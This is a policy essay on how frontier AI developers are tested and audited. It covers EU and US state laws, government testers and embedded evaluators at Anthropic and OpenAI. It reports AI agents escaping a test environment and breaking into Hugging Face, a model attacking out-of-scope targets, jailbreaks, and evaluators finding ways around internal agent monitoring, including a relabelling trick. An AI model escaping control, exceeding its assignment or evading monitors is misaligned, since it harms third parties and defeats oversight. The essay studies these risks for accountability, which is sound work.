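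Most developers say they also use outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using them "as appropriate" and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible". Each company decides when its condition is met. Most outsiders have tested models through an external interface shortly before release, so they could not examine how the developer controls AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) inside its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have each let outsiders work inside the company, but only briefly.

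Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when a developer shares confidential information for an outside assessment, the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A favourable report may therefore be accurate but cover only the questions the company wanted answered.

A developer can change its thresholds too. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a reasonable response to competition, but it means a company's promise can depend on what its least careful rival does.

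### The European Union

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives the details, and Georgetown University's CSET describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way.

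Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer writes a framework and a report on each model and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, these evaluators should get much more access to the model than customers have, including access to its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

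The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. In both cases, the developer first argues that it qualifies, and the AI Office has to notice if the argument is poor. The exemption for similar models is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it resembles the rule that let Boeing treat the 737 MAX as another 737. The other exemption is most likely to apply when there are few evaluators and many models to test.

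An early draft gave government a larger role. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the draft called for independent testing before deployment by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators. The adopted code uses independent evaluators, but the developer selects them.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the AI Office the formal authority to produce its own estimate. To have real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, it also needs staff who can do the testing.

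### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits. All three require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on their models, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of serious incidents.

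Under the Illinois law, for example, the developer still decides a great deal. The developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of models, but it writes the assessment method itself. When it releases a model, it summarizes the assessment and says how far outsiders were involved. It can do this in the system card it would probably have published anyway (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). It may also change its framework if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

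Developers can redact what they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These records should help an inquiry after an accident, but they are much less useful to an official who wants to question a test before anything goes wrong.

A large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that the processes work.

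The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so an auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run. That would be an improvement over SB 53. But a company that sets a very high threshold for danger and then follows its framework might well pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. A conflict-of-interest check can exclude someone who owns shares in the company, but it cannot stop an auditor from wanting next year's contract. That incentive was the main problem with Gujarat's old system.

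Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Even if every violation were detected, a $3 million fine alone would deter only those worth less than $3 million to the company. A few weeks' head start on a competitor could be worth far more. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine does, but only if someone discovers the violation.

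State officials may also become better able to check developers' risk assessments themselves. The New York law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block. A few good technical staff could not repeat a developer's tests, but they might know which results to ask about.

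Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with auditors. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. As introduced, neither bill required developers to be audited.

### The White House accord

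On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that fired its auditor after a critical report would break its promise to the president without breaking any law.

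| Rule | Who assesses | Who checks | Who sees the evidence | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer | Evaluators the developer selects, with two exemptions; the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office receives the framework and model reports | The European Commission, by fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | The developer | No required outside check | The public sees the framework and summaries; officials also receive risk assessments and incident reports | The attorney general, by penalties |
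| New York RAISE Act | The developer | A state office can assess developers | Much the same as in California | The attorney general, by penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | Much the same as in California, plus published audit results | The attorney general, by penalties |
| White House accord | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | The auditor and the company's board | The company itself |

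### How the rules fit the five arrangements

All these rules mix several of the arrangements described at the start. A safety framework is most like a contingency plan for spills. Officials must review and approve a spill plan, but an AI company can carry on without officials approving its framework or even reading it.

Developers supply the reports on their own models, much as pesticide companies supply the studies in a pesticide dossier. The EU comes closest to a conventional review, because its officials receive the full model report and can demand more. California and New York rely on the developer's plan and model report without an auditor, while Illinois adds an auditor, paid by the developer, in 2028. Under the accord, developers pay for audits, but there is no regulator to read the results.

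All of the rules also let the developer's tests serve as an internal model. Delegated certification is the only arrangement missing. No government certifies AI models, so there is no official finding to delegate.

### What government testers can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models themselves. They look mainly at whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that a company's staff may lack.

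Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to a developer's unreleased model. AISI is part of a government department and relies on agreements with companies. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A House draft from June 2026 would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

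Voluntary testing has still found problems that developers missed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the AI itself could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards.

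AISI can also compare companies, which a developer's own staff rarely can. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Readers can't learn this from a system card that says only that the safeguards performed well.

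In September 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show how often the public product would do the same, but they do suggest that much depends on those safeguards.

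CAISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. In 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but its parent department was promoting American AI, so CAISI had an interest in the comparison. Other researchers could download the same model and check the finding.

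When outsiders test an unreleased model, the company can limit the testing or decline to take part next time. Testers who need continued access therefore have some reason to be tactful, as do auditors who want to keep a client. The AI Office's legal powers avoid this problem, at least in principle.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

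California's case against OpenAI rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim for conduct that endangers a community. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

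OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

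Much of the state's evidence seems to come from OpenAI. Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, but he got that number from the company, which told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. There is no comparable count for OpenAI's competitors, so we can't conclude that it is more careless than they are. It might even have found more incidents because it searched more thoroughly. Bonta argues in the complaint that the extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent enough.

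If the suit succeeds, developers will have more reason to prevent such incidents, but perhaps also more reason not to look for them. The state laws' reporting duties partly address this, since a company that hides a serious incident risks a penalty, but they work less well for incidents the company never investigated.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace the state rules before Illinois' first audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It would require safety plans, incident reports and outside review, and would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the California, New York and Illinois laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

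On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve stricter state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Illinois could then probably keep its audits if the federal ones were weaker, although someone would have to decide which were stricter. Technology companies prefer a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads one of their trade groups, argued in December that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is weaker against the Illinois audits than against state AI laws in general, because the audits apply only to large developers.

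As of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

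## First cases of outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with some access to internal systems, staff and documents. This is called an embedded assessment. The evidence so far is a handful of case reports, all less than a year old. In each case, the company chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms with them.

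METR, the non-profit that wrote the template for safety frameworks, has done most of the outside evaluation inside AI companies. It accepts no payment for assessing risks, although the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The companies still choose METR as their evaluator, so it meets only half of the definition of independent analysis.

### Three short visits

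METR reported that a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of the company's AI agents and found previously unknown weaknesses.

The next case followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

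The investigators thus had the company's own records but still worked largely from summaries. An AI agent's mistakes would not necessarily favour OpenAI, as a company's own account might, but readers cannot tell how many mistakes remain in the report.

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood also tried a longer arrangement at OpenAI, with one researcher each. The researchers tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several ways around it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the premises.

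This pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so the findings may not describe the current system.

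### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

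Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's post).

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a system with three:

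- First tier: evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second tier: evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- Third tier: evaluators have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next one, from August. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on testing models and their behaviour, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

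Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Its definition of independence includes owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR seems to qualify, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it is funded by donations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

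It is harder to see how Accenture qualifies. The same article says that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. In China, cities regained influence over the firms that ran their air monitors by giving them other contracts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends to gain influence this way, but Accenture would have a lot to lose by offending it.

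### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, the day California sued it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each organization's task. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks all four were good choices.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

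METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The choice of the largest run is also reassuring, because OpenAI could not easily have picked it for being well behaved. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

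Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

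Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that its client might buy has an awkward reason to stay on good terms with that client, even if Goodfire has already refused.

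| Agreement | Duration | Access to systems and staff | Payment | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Unclear | Much like an employee's, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | None | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can criticize redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI authorizes | Unclear | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
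| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | None | Confidential information | After redaction |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and documents | None; OpenAI pays for computing | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
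| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Confidential information | Some findings as the work proceeds |

Transluce's staff will test at least one internal-only model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released, a limit that could matter a good deal. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

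Apollo has a different restriction. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a safeguard during a training run, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, for example from the run's records. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it lets the company decide whether some true statements become public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

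### Who controls what evaluators publish

The negotiations over these terms were difficult. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA, companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. METR works with several of those rivals. To limit the risk, Anthropic bars the six METR evaluators on its premises from sharing their work there, even with METR colleagues who assist Anthropic on other projects.

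Evaluators want readers to be able to judge their work. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' sources said the main obstacle was information that is both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it but could also explain why the model deceives its users.

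An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open during the talks. The published terms support this, at least compared with the summer pilot at OpenAI, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Transluce and Apollo have since obtained the right to say how OpenAI's redactions affect their conclusions. This improvement took only a few months, though readers still cannot see what was redacted.

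### "Employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics say the November agreements offer much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

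OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was granting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may support those commitments, but Altman's promise came before the accord and went further.

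The critics are right that the pilots fall short of what OpenAI promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is starting small. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening, since no law required them, but he thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from its commitment.

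Limits on conversations may do more damage than limits on documents, because evaluators can ask for a file only if they know or suspect that it exists, and employees are often the ones who could tell them. As Von Arx put it, employees "help you find your blind spots".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

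An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different reason, saying the three had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni and Korbak's account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a document might break a confidentiality policy while providing what an embedded assessment needs. Outsiders cannot judge either account without knowing what the employees shared and what OpenAI had authorized.

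The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is one side's account of private conversations, but the danger that employees will stay silent is plausible. At Boeing, even employees whose job was to act for the Federal Aviation Administration seem not to have told it about the 10-second simulator test. An AI developer's staff need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator, because careful employees will otherwise say nothing.

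### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's November 5 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is the most substantial result so far and the best available example of what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal data. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29, using internal data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the project began before the company's embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

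METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It was much less certain of its estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

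METR also listed reasons to doubt its figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

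Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The two estimates are close, given the uncertainty, so they do not suggest that Anthropic was hiding a dramatic change. But METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data, which no outsider could have done from published documents. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)).

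METR (2026) had less access for an earlier review, in May, of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the logic of the argument and a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR could show from the report that the case was weak, but it needed internal data to produce a rival estimate.

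Readers cannot check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, full publication could increase the risk METR was assessing. The public now depends on METR as well as on Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less reason to favour the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not merely confirming its own forecast.

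Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and some investors might welcome the news that its research had doubled in speed. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this finding is therefore limited evidence of how it would treat a finding that threatened a product.

The report also had no automatic consequence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the project as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. METR had gained knowledge, but Anthropic kept what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority.

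### Finding weaknesses and making systems safer

METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both companies. This is fairly good evidence that a few outsiders can notice problems a developer's own staff have missed, but poor evidence of how safe either company is. A long list of weaknesses may reflect a bad system or skilled testers, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that company's repairs.

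Coverage is another problem. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted by the announcement and said he hoped such access would become standard. The two views are compatible, since six evaluators can be far better than none and still miss a great deal.

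Bank examiners also work for a government that can give orders, but even that authority may not be enough. The government inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did not pursue signs of corrosion. The AI evaluators have similar opportunities to notice a problem, but their reported terms do not allow them to stop a training run or delay a release. To learn whether embedded assessments make AI safer, researchers would need to know how often findings change what a company does and whether those changes work.

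METR will have worked at both companies under different terms, so it may fairly soon be able to report which questions it could answer at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. That would give readers a much better idea of how much the additional access helps.

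## Proposals for independent evaluation of AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their current outside evaluators. Researchers have proposed more permanent arrangements, which differ mainly in who chooses and pays the evaluator, how much the evaluator can see and whether anyone has to act on the result.

### Audits with a stated level of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors check developers' safety claims and state how much confidence each audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels.

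| Level | What auditors do | What they could catch | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks and read some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months on records, interviews and repeats of the company's tests | Sloppy practice and selective reporting | Systems outside the sample; sustained deception | $1 million or more |
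| 3 | Have access to all systems and decisions for several years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Verify continuously, with several teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They stress that these dates and the costs are uncertain.

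The audit covers the company as well as its best-known model. A developer has many versions of its models, and an auditor could correctly find the public product safe while a riskier internal version runs with broader permissions. Small changes to a product can also make a finding obsolete within weeks, so each certificate would name the version and settings it covers and expire when either changes.

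A non-profit oversight body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw accreditation for bad work. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator as possible ways to pay for audits, but do not settle on one. They say that at level 3 the money must come from someone other than the developer.

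### Evaluators and examiners on site

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the company continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar risk work. The company would grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models pursue the goals the company intended.

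Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues propose later adding a government body as a last resort. The developer would also state publicly which recommendations it accepts and report its progress on them.

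METR's three-week visit to Anthropic shows why this access matters. Part of Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitoring missed it. METR said this would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Resident examiners would do similar work for a government. Charnock and colleagues cite several papers, including Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown's *Supervising Risk* (2026), for the idea of learning from industries with on-site reviews. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Some senior examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

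An AI agency on this model would choose its own examiners and have legal authority to demand records and order changes. However, bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so the public might learn less from resident examiners than from quarterly reports by private evaluators.

### Other ways to pay and to decide

After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, which became the first TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls for AI companies to cooperate in a similar way before a disaster. TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam, belongs to the same tradition, so a history of inspection does not protect a certifier from pressure by a paying client. To address this, the paper proposes a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators.

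Each company would pay perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. The non-profit would also set eligibility rules and approve testing methods. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. A $50 million contribution would pay for about 50 audits at $1 million each, the low end for level 2. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers may record very little.

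Under a licensing system, the government would set an acceptable level of risk and license private verifiers to check whether developers stay below it. California's SB 813 proposed a voluntary version that would give certified developers some legal protection, but Brundage and colleagues warn against offering broad protection in exchange for shallow audits. Verifiers could also compete for clients by being lenient unless the government checks their work.

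A government could instead employ the evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts, and they do not want one institution to control all oversight of AI. But only a government can compel a company to cooperate.

The table gives the simplest version of the last two designs and of resident examiners, because actual laws would vary.

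| | Graded audits | Embedded assessments | Resident examiners | Common fund | Licensed verifiers | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The developer, at least at lower levels | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Government | The fund | The developer, from a licensed list | Government |
| Who pays | The developer at first; someone else from level 3 | Undecided, but pay cannot depend on findings | Government, perhaps from fees | Developers, through the fund | The developer | Government |
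| Access | Limited at level 1, complete at level 4 | Like that of internal risk staff | Records the law covers | Enough for the assessment, through secure systems | Set by the licence | By agreement, or by law |
| Who sets the method | The auditor, within common standards | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Government | The evaluator, from methods the fund approves | The verifier | Government |
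| Who publishes | The developer, in a summary the auditor vouches for | The evaluator, every quarter | Usually nobody | Undecided | Undecided | Government |
| Who re-checks the evaluator | An oversight body | Colleagues who work off site | An inspector general | Accreditation bodies | The licensing agency | Legislators or official auditors |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer | Government, if the law allows | The developer | Government, if certification is compulsory | Government, if the law allows |

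### How the features have worked elsewhere

Under the common fund, auditors would be paid centrally and chosen independently, as in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie also call for a second person to review assessments, but they do not propose random back-checks. The Gujarat result came from the whole package of measures, including back-checks, so it only partly supports their fund.

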